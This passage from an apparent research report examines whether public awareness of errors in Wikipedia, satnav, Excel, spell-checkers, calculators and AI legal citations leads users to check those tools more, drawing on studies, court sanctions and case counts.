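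Awareness did lower people's ratings of Wikipedia. In *The Perceived Credibility of Online Encyclopedias Among Children*, Flanagin and Metzger surveyed 2,747 Americans aged 11 to 18, who found Wikipedia fairly credible but knew about the potential problems of anonymous, amateur writing. Mothe and Sahut summarize related experiments by Flanagin and Metzger, in which teenagers gave more weight to the encyclopedia's name than to the text and were more skeptical of Wikipedia than adults were. People found the same information more credible under Britannica's name than under Wikipedia's. Discounting text because of its source lowers belief in true and false statements alike.

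According to School Library Journal (2019), an advisory panel of experts was more likely than students to judge the particular Wikipedia article they were reading, noting its scope and the quality of its references. That is much closer to calibration, but it depends on knowing what good references look like, which people don't learn from a warning that anyone can edit the site.

### Satellite navigation

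News outlets have reported so often on drivers who follow bad satellite navigation (satnav) directions into lakes and deserts that the phenomenon has a nickname, "Death by GPS". *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) had to rely on these news reports for data because the police departments and safety agencies the researchers contacted kept no records of such cases. The researchers searched English-language news published from 2010 onward and found 408 relevant articles. Many were opinion columns about the phenomenon, a sign of how well known it had become. After excluding those columns and duplicate reports, the researchers had 158 separate incidents, in which 52 people died.

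Crashes made up 57% of the incidents, and another 20% left people stranded. In one, a Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option and got stuck on a poorly maintained road in Nevada. They were there for 49 days, and the husband died. Others were merely embarrassing. A group of skiers bound for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, arrived in Plagne, a town 715 kilometers away.

News reports gave enough detail to identify how the technology had contributed to about 120 of the incidents. In 64 of these (53%), the map had missing or wrong information about a road. The road itself was nearly always on the map, and only five cases involved missing or misplaced features. The map usually lacked information about the road's physical condition, such as its surface or width (30 incidents, or 25%), or about the height of its bridges (17, or 14%). As a result, the software sent ordinary cars down tracks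 fit only for off-road vehicles and sent trucks under bridges that were too low for them.

Not all of these people were overrelying on their devices. Distraction played a part in 21 of the deadly incidents, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Looking at the screen instead of the road is a different mistake from accepting wrong directions.

In other cases the driver plainly accepted the directions. A Belgian woman trying to reach a nearby train station drove to Croatia, past road signs in several languages. A driver who ended up in a swamp said that she did not know the area and "just thought it was okay". Where the reports gave enough information to tell, 78% of incidents involved people away from home. Lin and colleagues note that people probably use satnav more in unfamiliar places, which would explain some of this imbalance. But visitors also know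 less about the area, so they can often check the directions only against what they see from the car.

The crashes were also unusual. Of the 90 crashes, 57% involved a single vehicle, compared with 15% in a representative sample of crashes reported to American police. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42%, compared with less than 2% in the police sample. We would expect this pattern if drivers were following directions onto roads that did not fit their vehicles. But reporters are more likely to cover a truck wedged under a bridge than a rear-end collision, so the true difference is probably smaller.

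These disasters show that some drivers kept following bad satnav directions despite years of jokes and news stories about such mistakes. They cannot show how often drivers check their directions, because they leave out everyone who saw the dirt track ahead and turned around, and there is no count of the journeys on which satnav gave bad directions.

Evidence since then is stronger on how many people use navigation systems than on whether they check the directions. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* reports that more than a billion people use these systems. It also describes a study by researchers at the University of St. Gallen, who found news reports of 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023 in which navigation systems disrupted traffic. Half of the disruptions were traffic jams, and a third involved heavy vehicles on roads not built for so many of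 them.

Most of these cases are poor examples of overreliance, because a driver who leaves a jammed highway for a village street may save time by following the directions, even though the villagers have to put up with the traffic. A better example comes from Herisau in eastern Switzerland, where cars and delivery trucks looking for a residential street keep getting stuck on a steep gravel hiking trail that is closed to vehicles. Residents say that the drivers follow their navigation instead of the signs. Checking the signs takes only a glance, but some drivers still don't do it. Nobody has counted how many others read the sign and turn back.

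### Did the tools deserve more use?

Both tools improved, so people may have been right to use them more. After the Seigenthaler affair, Wikipedia announced that it would stop unregistered users from creating new pages, according to KidzSearch's *Wikipedia Seigenthaler biography incident*. In 2020, Piccardi and colleagues described its content as generally up to date and of high quality. Satnav makers added live traffic information to address a common complaint. The likely alternatives also had faults. Britannica's science entries averaged three errors each, and drivers got lost with paper maps too.

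The same reasoning excuses some of the failure to check, since, as Fok and Weld point out, deferring to a highly reliable source can be sensible. The 158 navigation disasters came from several years of driving in at least five countries. The count is surely too low, but even a figure many times larger would be tiny next to the number of journeys. Verifying every turn on a routine trip would be a waste of time.

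This reply is convincing about use and about checking in routine cases, but weaker where there was a visible reason for doubt. In the satnav incidents, people got stranded more often than expected on dirt roads and in bad weather, both of which a driver can see. A British couple and their children, following what they thought was a major shortcut, spent four days stuck on an unpaved road in Australia after torrential rain turned it to mud. The device's average accuracy was little help to them because the device was least dependable on that kind of road. A calibrated driver would follow the directions through a city without checking them, but become suspicious when the pavement ended.

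For Wikipedia, the equivalent would be to trust long, well-sourced articles and check short ones with no references. The reading logs don't show whether people do this. None of these researchers tracked both a tool's error rate and its users' checking over time, so people may have checked less only because there were fewer errors to catch.

### Tools that famous errors did damage

Wikipedia and satnav both remained in use after their errors became famous, so studying only tools like these will suggest that famous errors do not drive users away, whether or not that is generally true. It will also distort the evidence on checking. Tools tend to survive because they are usually right, which gives people less reason to check them, so users in general will look more careless than they are.

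Experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that some tools should have lost users once their errors became famous. One plausible explanation for why some tools did and others did not is that people leave when they can see the errors immediately and have something else to turn to. A wrong date in Wikipedia or a wrong total in a spreadsheet looks exactly like a right one, so users don't see the error immediately. Three well-known failures, the Apple Newton, Apple Maps and Google Flu Trends, provide a rough test of this explanation.

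The Newton was a handheld computer that Apple began selling in August 1993 for about $700. It was supposed to turn handwriting into text, but did this so badly that the comic strip *Doonesbury* spent a week making fun of it that same month, and *The Simpsons* joined in a year later. Newton owners could spot errors without checking, because they knew what they had just written and saw the wrong word appear on the screen. A paper notebook was also an excellent substitute. In 1996 Palm began selling another, a pocket computer called the Pilot that cost about $300. Its users had to learn a simplified alphabet, but it read their writing much more reliably.

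The explanation fits the Newton's early reputation better than its cancellation. Apple had greatly improved the handwriting recognition by 1996, two years before it canceled the product. By then the Newton was also bigger and more expensive than its rival, and Steve Jobs, who had returned to run a company that was losing money, was cutting most of its product lines. Visible errors gave the Newton a bad reputation that outlasted them, but price, size and Apple's finances probably had as much to do with its cancellation.

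Apple Maps is a better test because the substitute was free and did the same job. People who could see the app's errors did rush to the substitute. In September 2012, Apple replaced the Google-based map app on the iPhone with its own, and users immediately shared pictures of melted-looking bridges and misplaced towns. Nine days after the release, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologized and suggested that customers try competing maps while Apple fixed its own. Google released Google Maps for the iPhone in December, and people downloaded it more than ten million times in two days.

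In 2015, three years after the widely mocked launch of Apple Maps, Apple told the Associated Press that iPhone owners were using the app more than three times as often as its next most popular competitor. The figure is Apple's own, but it is believable that Apple Maps was ahead. Apple had corrected many errors, and the app came with the phone and opened whenever someone tapped an address. The corrections and the convenient default undid much of the damage from the launch.

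The publicity did not protect everyone who kept using Apple Maps. In December 2012, after almost three months of ridicule, police in the Australian state of Victoria warned drivers not to rely on it. People trying to reach the town of Mildura had followed it into a national park about 70 kilometers away, where some were stranded for up to 24 hours without food or water. The app's melted-looking bridges were obviously wrong, but drivers had no way to see that Mildura was in the wrong place unless they already knew where it was. Obvious errors can drive people away from a tool without helping the remaining users spot errors that are harder to see.

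Google Flu Trends fits the explanation least. From 2008, Google used the number of flu-related searches to estimate how many people had the flu, ahead of the official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Ordinary visitors to the site couldn't tell when an estimate was wrong, but experts could, because the CDC's figures arrived a week or two later. In the winter of 2012–13, Google's estimates were about twice as high as the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and that simply projecting the CDC's slightly outdated figures forward worked better. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015 and gave its data to research groups instead.

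This response came from a small group of specialists and had little to do with public disappointment. They compared every estimate with an independent measurement, published the results, and had a better method available. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's data with the CDC's older figures predicted flu better than either did alone, and they did not recommend abandoning the tool. Of the responses described here, this comes closest to what the strong form of the prediction requires, because it corrected for a known error and kept what was useful. But the specialists could do this only because they received an independent measurement every week, in the same units as the estimate, whereas Wikipedia's readers receive no regular list of the false statements they have believed.

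Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and these were hand-picked, as were the examples of tools that survived. A stronger test would start with a list of tools whose errors made the news, compiled before anyone knew which would last. Still, the cases suggest that the two conditions together can drive away many of a tool's users, at least for a while, and that neither alone is enough to make the remaining users more discerning.

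People also leave a tool for reasons unrelated to its errors, as Wikipedia's recent decline in traffic shows. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Seets and colleagues. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), by a former chair of the foundation's board, puts the decline since 2016 at 9%, while the internet grew by 83%. The foundation blames generative AI and AI search summaries for the recent fall. If it is right, twenty years of warnings about Wikipedia's accuracy drove away fewer readers than the arrival of more convenient AI tools, which are also known for making things up.

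## Do people catch the mistakes of spreadsheets, spell-checkers and calculators?

The closest thing to a direct test of the prediction comes from genetics. Researchers measured how often one software error appeared in papers published before and after the error became widely known, and found it about as common afterward.

Microsoft Excel turns entries that look like dates into dates, including some gene symbols. When a scientist opens a list of genes in Excel with the default settings, SEPT1 becomes 1-Sep and MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar. Excel shows no warning, and a list may have thousands of rows. Reformatting the cell as text does not restore the symbol, because Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900. A SEPT1 that Excel converted in 2016 would become 42614.

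*Mistaken Identifiers* described the problem in 2004, but it became much better known in 2016, when researchers scanned the Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals. Of the 3,597 papers with lists of genes in Excel, 704 (19.6%) contained gene names that Excel had converted. The finding spread through technology news and social media. A Language Log blogger who had run into the problem a dozen years earlier was amazed, in *Excel invents genes*, that it still happened.

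### Did the publicity help?

Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, expected the errors to become rarer after 2016. Mark Ziemann, who had worked on the 2016 scan, was also on this team. They collected 166,139 open-access genomics papers published from 2014 to 2020 and wrote software to search the attached Excel files for gene names that had turned into dates or numbers. Of the 11,117 papers with at least one gene list, the software flagged 3,470. The researchers then checked every suspect file by hand and cleared only 34 papers, which left 3,436 with errors, or 30.9% of the papers with gene lists.

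| Year | Papers with gene lists in Excel | Papers with converted names | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 936 | 282 | 30.1% |
| 2015 | 1,491 | 490 | 32.9% |
| 2016 | 1,579 | 471 | 29.8% |
| 2017 | 1,412 | 440 | 31.2% |
| 2018 | 1,653 | 464 | 28.1% |
| 2019 | 1,823 | 591 | 32.4% |
| 2020 | 2,223 | 698 | 31.4% |

The share varied by a few points, with no trend. The pooled share was 31.8% for 2014 and 2015, before the publicity, and 30.8% for 2017 to 2020. Chance could easily produce a one-point difference in samples of this size. The figures are consistent with a real fall of up to about three points, but not with a large one. The number of affected papers more than doubled between 2014 and 2020, but so did the number of papers with gene lists.

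The two scans measured different things, so the rise from 19.6% in the first to 30.9% in the second doesn't show that scientists became more careless, although the researchers themselves wrote in The Conversation that the problem was "actually getting worse". The first scan covered 18 journals, while the second found gene lists in 741. The second also counted five-digit numbers like 42614, which the first had missed and which accounted for 15.7% of the affected files in a subset that the researchers examined. Leaving those out would lower the 30.9% to roughly 26%, so they explain a little under half of the gap. The second scan's yearly figures are a better guide to the trend, because the researchers measured every year in the same way. Those figures are flat, with errors already in 30.1% of papers from 2014, two years before the publicity.

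This evidence has an advantage over the histories of Wikipedia and satnav, which both improved as people used them more. Excel was still converting SEPT1 to a date when Abeysooriya and colleagues tested it in 2021, so a fall in errors before then would probably have meant that scientists were taking more care. Some improvement could still be hidden, because each paper had more chances to contain an error if gene lists grew longer over these years. Some papers from 2017 must also have included spreadsheets prepared before the publicity, though few from 2020 would have.

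A bigger limitation is that nobody measured awareness. The researchers assumed the news had spread, writing in *Gene name errors: Redux* (2021), a blog post about the study, that they "thought that the broader genomics community would know about it by now". Many scientists apparently did not. In *The importance of being the HGNC*, Bruford, Braschi and colleagues (2022) write that people working with tens of thousands of genes often had no idea that Excel was changing the names.

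This tests the effect of publicity more than the effect of awareness. Some scientists may never have heard about the problem, and others may have heard but not checked. Anyone who knows what to look for can check easily by sorting the column of gene names, which brings any dates to the top.

The rates at individual journals suggest that awareness alone is not enough to prevent these errors. BMC Bioinformatics published the first description of the problem in 2004, and researchers who publish there presumably know more about it than most biologists. Yet 19 of its 77 papers with gene lists (25%) contained converted names, and the rate at PLOS Computational Biology was the same. Both are below the overall rate of 31%, so expertise may have helped a little. The comparison is rough, because the error rate also depends on the species and on how many genes a paper lists. It was 39% for papers on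 mice and 15% for papers on *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that geneticists often study.

### Renaming the genes

The 2016 scan led to a fix that works even for scientists who are no more careful than before or have never heard of the problem. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which names human genes, changed the symbols of 27 genes that Excel was turning into dates. MARCH1 became MARCHF1, and SEPT1 became SEPTIN1.

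They don't protect everyone. When Abeysooriya and colleagues pasted gene names from many other species into Excel, it converted 1,544 of them, from 104 groups of organisms. Which names Excel converts also depends on its language settings. The human gene AGO2 sometimes became August 2, probably on computers set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese.

Microsoft was slower to act. In 2022 it gave testers a setting that turned off some automatic conversions, but not yet the conversion to dates, according to its *Control data conversions in Excel*. Fifadra (2023) announced an improved version for all users that October in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*. Excel still converts data by default, as Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* explains, although Gizmodo's *Microsoft fixes Excel feature that forced scientists to rename human genes* (2023) presented the setting as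 the solution to the gene problem. Unlike the new gene symbols, this remedy depends on awareness, because scientists have to know about the problem before they would think of turning the conversion off.

Nobody seems to have published a yearly error rate for papers from after 2020, so the effect of these changes is unknown. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) mentions a 2023 follow-up that found the errors still appearing, but it cites the 2021 paper. Old errors do still circulate. For *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, researchers reused a gene dataset and had to drop 18 symbols that Excel had turned into dates.

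### Spell-checkers and strong writers

The gene studies counted errors in finished papers, so they don't show what people do at the moment software misleads them. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied this with a spelling and grammar checker. They asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, with the checker on for 37 and off for the other 28. They also divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their scores on the verbal part of a standardized test.

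The letter contained 15 traps: five mistakes that Word flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct phrases that it flagged as wrong. For example, it suggested changing "regression" to "regressions" in "Multiple regression was run".

Word's checker helped both groups correct the mistakes it flagged, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. But it made the stronger writers worse at finding the mistakes it missed. They found many more of these than the weaker writers did when the checker was off. When it was on, they left about twice as many uncorrected and did no better than the weaker writers. Researchers who study automation call this an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Both groups also made correct phrases wrong on Word's advice, which is a commission error.

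An early stage of the study, with 33 undergraduates, produced more dramatic totals, according to a summary of an Associated Press report that Farber (2003) passed on in *Beware the spelling checker*. Students with higher verbal scores averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while those with lower scores averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it.

These totals make the checker look worse than it would on an ordinary letter, because the researchers chose test items on which it was wrong twice as often as it was right. The result for missed mistakes is harder to dismiss, because stronger writers could find these mistakes without the checker, but those who had it on apparently took the lack of a colored line to mean that nothing was wrong. With 65 students in four groups, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

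Most of these students had probably seen Word flag a correct sentence before, so they were unlikely to think it was infallible, though the researchers did not ask them. The researchers also did not warn any students about errors. They suggested that a warning label on the software might help, but did not test one.

### Calculators that gave wrong answers

People have more reason to trust a calculator than a grammar checker, and they catch few calculator errors unless the answer is absurd. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, told students that they were trying out a tutoring program and gave them math problems with an on-screen calculator. In the first study, half of the 240 students had a calculator that added 15% to the correct answer on two of six problems. For 1994 minus 1942, it displayed 60 instead of 52. The researchers counted students as suspicious of an answer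 if they entered the correct answer anyway or repeated the calculation.

Among students who used the calculator on that problem, 21% (20 of 94) were suspicious. On the other rigged problem, dividing 6,766 by 12, only 7% (8 of 109) were suspicious. When the program asked for feedback at the end, 4 of the 120 students with the rigged calculator mentioned any suspicion.

It was reasonable for most of these students to accept the answer, since ordinary calculators almost never get the arithmetic wrong. But people mistype numbers or choose the wrong operation, and then even a working calculator displays a wrong answer. They may catch the mistake only if they notice that the answer looks odd.

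In the second study, with 120 students, the calculator added 120% to the correct answers. Errors of 30%, 60% and 90% had raised suspicion only slightly in pilot tests. Half of the students saw plain arithmetic, while the other half saw the same calculations as everyday questions, such as the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, which the calculator gave as 114. Suspicion rose to 61% (53 of 87) on this problem, but only to 15% (16 of 110) on the division problem.

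Students who saw the everyday questions were more likely to be suspicious. The researchers compared the studies and found that larger errors raised suspicion mainly when the problems were concrete. An error of 120% is obvious if it makes someone's grandmother 114, but people can easily miss it in a column of figures. Students who were better with numbers were also more likely to notice the errors, although they used the calculator just as much as the others.

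People often failed to notice even when an answer broke basic rules of arithmetic. When the calculator displayed 3.45 for 0.5 times 0.9, which cannot be more than 1, only 26 of the 99 people who used it were suspicious.

The students may not have cared about getting the answers right, so in a third study the researchers offered 122 students a $5 gift card if they scored in the top 15%. *When calculators lie* reports that these students scored higher on a general math test than those in the earlier studies, but were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator than students in the second study. On the two rigged problems from before, 55% (53 of 96) and 30% (28 of 94) were suspicious. A small chance of winning $5 is a weak incentive, so the study does not show that an accountant with a job at stake would be equally trusting.

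Students who noticed the calculator make an error went on using it as much as before. That could be reasonable if they also watched it more closely, but the evidence on whether they did is mixed. In the second study, students who had been suspicious earlier were not significantly more likely to be suspicious of later errors. In the third study they were, but that result deserves little weight because the statistical model behind it produced such extreme estimates.

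The spell-checker and calculator experiments show that people who haven't been warned miss many errors they have the skill to catch, and do best when an answer clashes with something they already know. Neither experiment had a group that received a warning, so they don't show how much a warning would help. Later researchers have tested warnings on AI users, and an older experiment tested them on people building spreadsheets.

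### Warning people who build spreadsheets

Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, warned people about their own mistakes, not the software's. He had 55 business students each build two spreadsheets from written instructions. About half of them first read, in bold type, that 80% of earlier students had made errors on one task and 40% on the other. 25% of the warned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% of the rest.

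This is evidence for the prediction, since knowing the error rate seems to have led some students to work more carefully. Panko called the result encouraging because the share had more than tripled, while *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes it as a "minor improvement after stark and blatant warning". Both descriptions are fair. The difference was about seven students against two, which is not statistically significant on the usual two-sided test, and three-quarters of the warned students still got at least one spreadsheet wrong.

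The warning's effect also seemed to weaken as the students worked. Before they started, the warned students put their chance of making an error at 56% on average, compared with 37% for the others. By the time they finished, the averages were 43% and 31%, and the difference was no longer significant. Panko attributes the rise in confidence to people catching some errors as they work, which makes them feel they are good at it. Panko later pointed out in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) that people remember the errors they fixed but don't know how many are left.

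In an earlier experiment in the same paper, students who worked alone put their chance of having made an error at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. When Panko showed these results to one class and asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the few with no errors, well over half did. In terms of the five links, they now knew that errors were common but did not believe that their own spreadsheet was likely to contain one.

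Thorne and Collins classified 121 real-world spreadsheet disasters that made the news between 1995 and 2026, and found the same simple mistakes throughout. In 1995 an accountant at the investment company Fidelity left out a minus sign, which turned a $1.3 billion loss into a gain. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that a single wrong date had cost it about $92 million. Like the satnav reports, the collection includes only failures that became public, so it can't establish Thorne and Collins's conclusion that telling people to be more careful has not worked. But it shows that such mistakes still get past the staff of large financial institutions, who have every reason to know about them.

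A regulator's warning did not stop such mistakes either. In August 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland published a spreadsheet that revealed the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 of its officers and staff. That November, Britain's data protection regulator told public authorities to stop releasing original spreadsheets in response to information requests, because they can contain data that the sender does not see. South Gloucestershire Council later published a spreadsheet with hidden worksheets that exposed the personal details of 625 people. The warning may have prevented other breaches, which would never have made the news. Thorne and Collins recommend that organizations block the release of original spreadsheets, so that safety does not depend on employees remembering the warning.

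## Did lawyers check more once invented citations were punished?

Courts have fined, suspended and publicly embarrassed lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, but other lawyers have kept doing it. It is hard to tell whether lawyers check more than they used to, because a lawyer who finds a fake citation and deletes it leaves no public record.

Lawyers are about the most favorable test of the prediction that awareness of AI errors reduces overreliance. Invented citations are among the best-known AI errors, and anyone can check in minutes whether a case exists by typing its citation into a free website. In US federal courts, whoever signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they made a reasonable inquiry into whether existing law supports it. A judge can fine the signer personally, and the other side usually has a lawyer looking for mistakes. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms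 have no such opponent and face no fine. If awareness doesn't lead lawyers to check, it is unlikely to lead the general public to do so.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. The account of what happened next follows Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

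Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. When he then asked for supporting cases, and then for more, ChatGPT invented them.

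Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of those missing. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. The judge could not find the cases either and ordered the lawyers who had cited them to produce copies.

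On April 25 they filed excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. One, from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and said the opening passages alone would have revealed the problem.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and it answered that the case was real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. He gave the court conflicting accounts of this exchange. In his first affidavit, he presented the answer as an assurance that had misled him. In a later declaration, he wrote that he had asked only after the judge demanded an explanation in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake.

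Schwartz had also searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. At the hearing he said he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get: "I just never thought it could be made up." In terms of the five links, he checked and found a problem, but explained it away.

By late April, Schwartz knew that neither Avianca's lawyers nor Judge Castel could find the cases. Castel concluded that Schwartz and his colleague had deliberately avoided learning the truth. On June 22, 2023, he fined them and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He chose the amount to deter other lawyers as well as these two.

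### What courts and bars did next

Bar associations and other judges soon issued warnings too. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a 2025 study of public defenders, mentions more than 100 orders from judges across the United States, some banning AI-generated filings and others requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI. In July 2024, the American Bar Association told lawyers that they must verify what AI gives them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes proposed rules in California and Texas. California's would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas's would require anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations and quotations are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state has already added a similar requirement to its court rules.

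Most of these measures restate a duty lawyers already had, so they work mainly as warnings. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule for AI use but decided against it.

The largest penalties now far exceed the $5,000 in *Mata*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that an Alabama lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's legal fees, and that the judge recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the penalties totaled $110,204. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months.

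Those are the extremes. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, examined 587 US entries involving lawyers in a public database of such cases. Only 158 (27%) recorded a payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments was $3,000. Only 116 (20%) recorded a professional sanction, such as a suspension. Some judges impose no penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of wrong or hallucinated citations. A lawyer who follows the news may therefore know that the worst penalties are ruinous but not expect to receive one.

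Judges have doubted that milder penalties work. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) quotes a February 2025 ruling that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The judge could see that some lawyers still filed invented citations, but had no way to count how many the sanctions had deterred.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in court. He lists a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. This is usually a fake citation, but can also be a false quotation or a false description of a real case. He also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. The database leaves out errors that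 nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) followed the count through the database's first year, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the latest total.

| Date | Cases listed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | Willison |
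| June 9, 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | eDiscovery Today |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

These totals show how many cases Charlotin had found by each date, not how many cases courts decided between those dates. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the database listed 2,203 cases in October 2026, of which 1,264 were from that year. The other 939 were from earlier years, about 250 more than the database had listed in mid-December 2025. Courts decided some of those roughly 250 cases in the last two weeks of December, but most were probably older cases that Charlotin found later.

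Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted in October 2026, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The gap is wider in Britain, where Lee (2026) provisionally classified 64% of the 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* as self-represented and 18% as lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

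People representing themselves are a poor test of the prediction because they often don't know AI can invent cases, according to rulings cited by Liu and colleagues, and usually have no access to commercial databases. Lawyers are a better test, and Vaquill's count of the database's US entries involving them rose from 4 for 2023 to 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026.

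Canadian figures that don't rely on Charlotin show a similar rise. Law360 Canada published a study that searched Canadian decisions for fictitious citations, whoever had filed them. It found them in 7 decisions from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026.

### Who the lawyers were and what they said

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn reviews the court orders behind 114 US cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. By Pfefferkorn's count, half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers.

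This doesn't prove that lawyers in small firms are more careless, because small firms dominate the American legal profession and Pfefferkorn did not compare her figures with small firms' share of court filings. But it is plausible that they have more trouble checking. A large firm can assign a junior lawyer to look up every citation and pays for full access to the commercial databases, while Schwartz's firm had neither a Westlaw nor a LexisNexis account.

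The lawyers gave several explanations. Pfefferkorn writes that in many of the cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results. Drawing on reporting by 404 Media, she also describes heavy caseloads, misplaced trust in co-counsel or junior staff, health problems and caregiving. Liu and colleagues cite three cases from 2025 and 2026 in which lawyers blamed a lack of time.

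More publicity could reduce ignorance, which is a failure at the first link, but it can do little about a lack of time, which is a failure at the third. Lawyers' explanations are weak evidence of how common each problem is, because a lawyer facing a fine has a strong motive to plead ignorance, which sounds more innocent than not bothering to check. Castel caught Schwartz changing his story, and in November 2023 a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer who had falsely blamed an intern.

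Some lawyers seem to have learned that ChatGPT invents cases, but not that other AI tools can too. Pfefferkorn found that 34 of the 114 orders named the tool used, including 18 that named ChatGPT and 6 that named Westlaw's AI tools. Of the 117 later entries Vaquill examined that named a tool, roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026, an appeals court dealing with a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel warned that the risk remains even when a trusted company sells the tool.

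These products look up real documents before answering, which reduces invention but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools, although LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls that study outdated. A lawyer who switched from ChatGPT to such a tool after reading about *Mata* lowered the risk of invented citations but still had to check the tool's answers.

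### Lawyers who had already been warned

In a few cases, ignorance of the risk can't explain the errors, because the lawyers had already been trained or sanctioned. In *Gardner v. Combs*, decided in New Jersey in December 2025, the lawyer had already been sanctioned in another case and claimed to have taken a course on generative AI, according to Charlotin. The judge fined the lawyer $6,000 and made a referral to the bar. Four days later, a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified the lawyers in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* and ordered an audit of all their past filings. The court had found five other cases in which the same firm or attorney admitted misusing AI, even though the attorneys had attended training.

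Knowing a great deal about AI was not enough to prevent these errors either. In November 2026, a Delaware judge fined a lawyer who led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 of its staff. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the brief attributed fake quotations to real cases. When the lawyer learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but did not correct his false description of what the courts had decided. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not fine the firm.

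Other lawyers also failed to check after someone had pointed to specific errors. In June 2026, Masnick wrote about lawyers for an anti-pornography group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which counsel kept citing fake cases after being alerted to them, then told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate.

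Such cases show that warnings, training and even fines can fail, but not how often. Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers who appeared more than once in her 114 cases. One of them had four cases in 30 days, so the first ruling may have come too late to change what he filed in the others. Lawyers who took a course and then checked every citation would not appear in her data. A useful study would compare how many fake citations trained and untrained lawyers file when both groups use AI equally often.

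### Did the rate of checking change?

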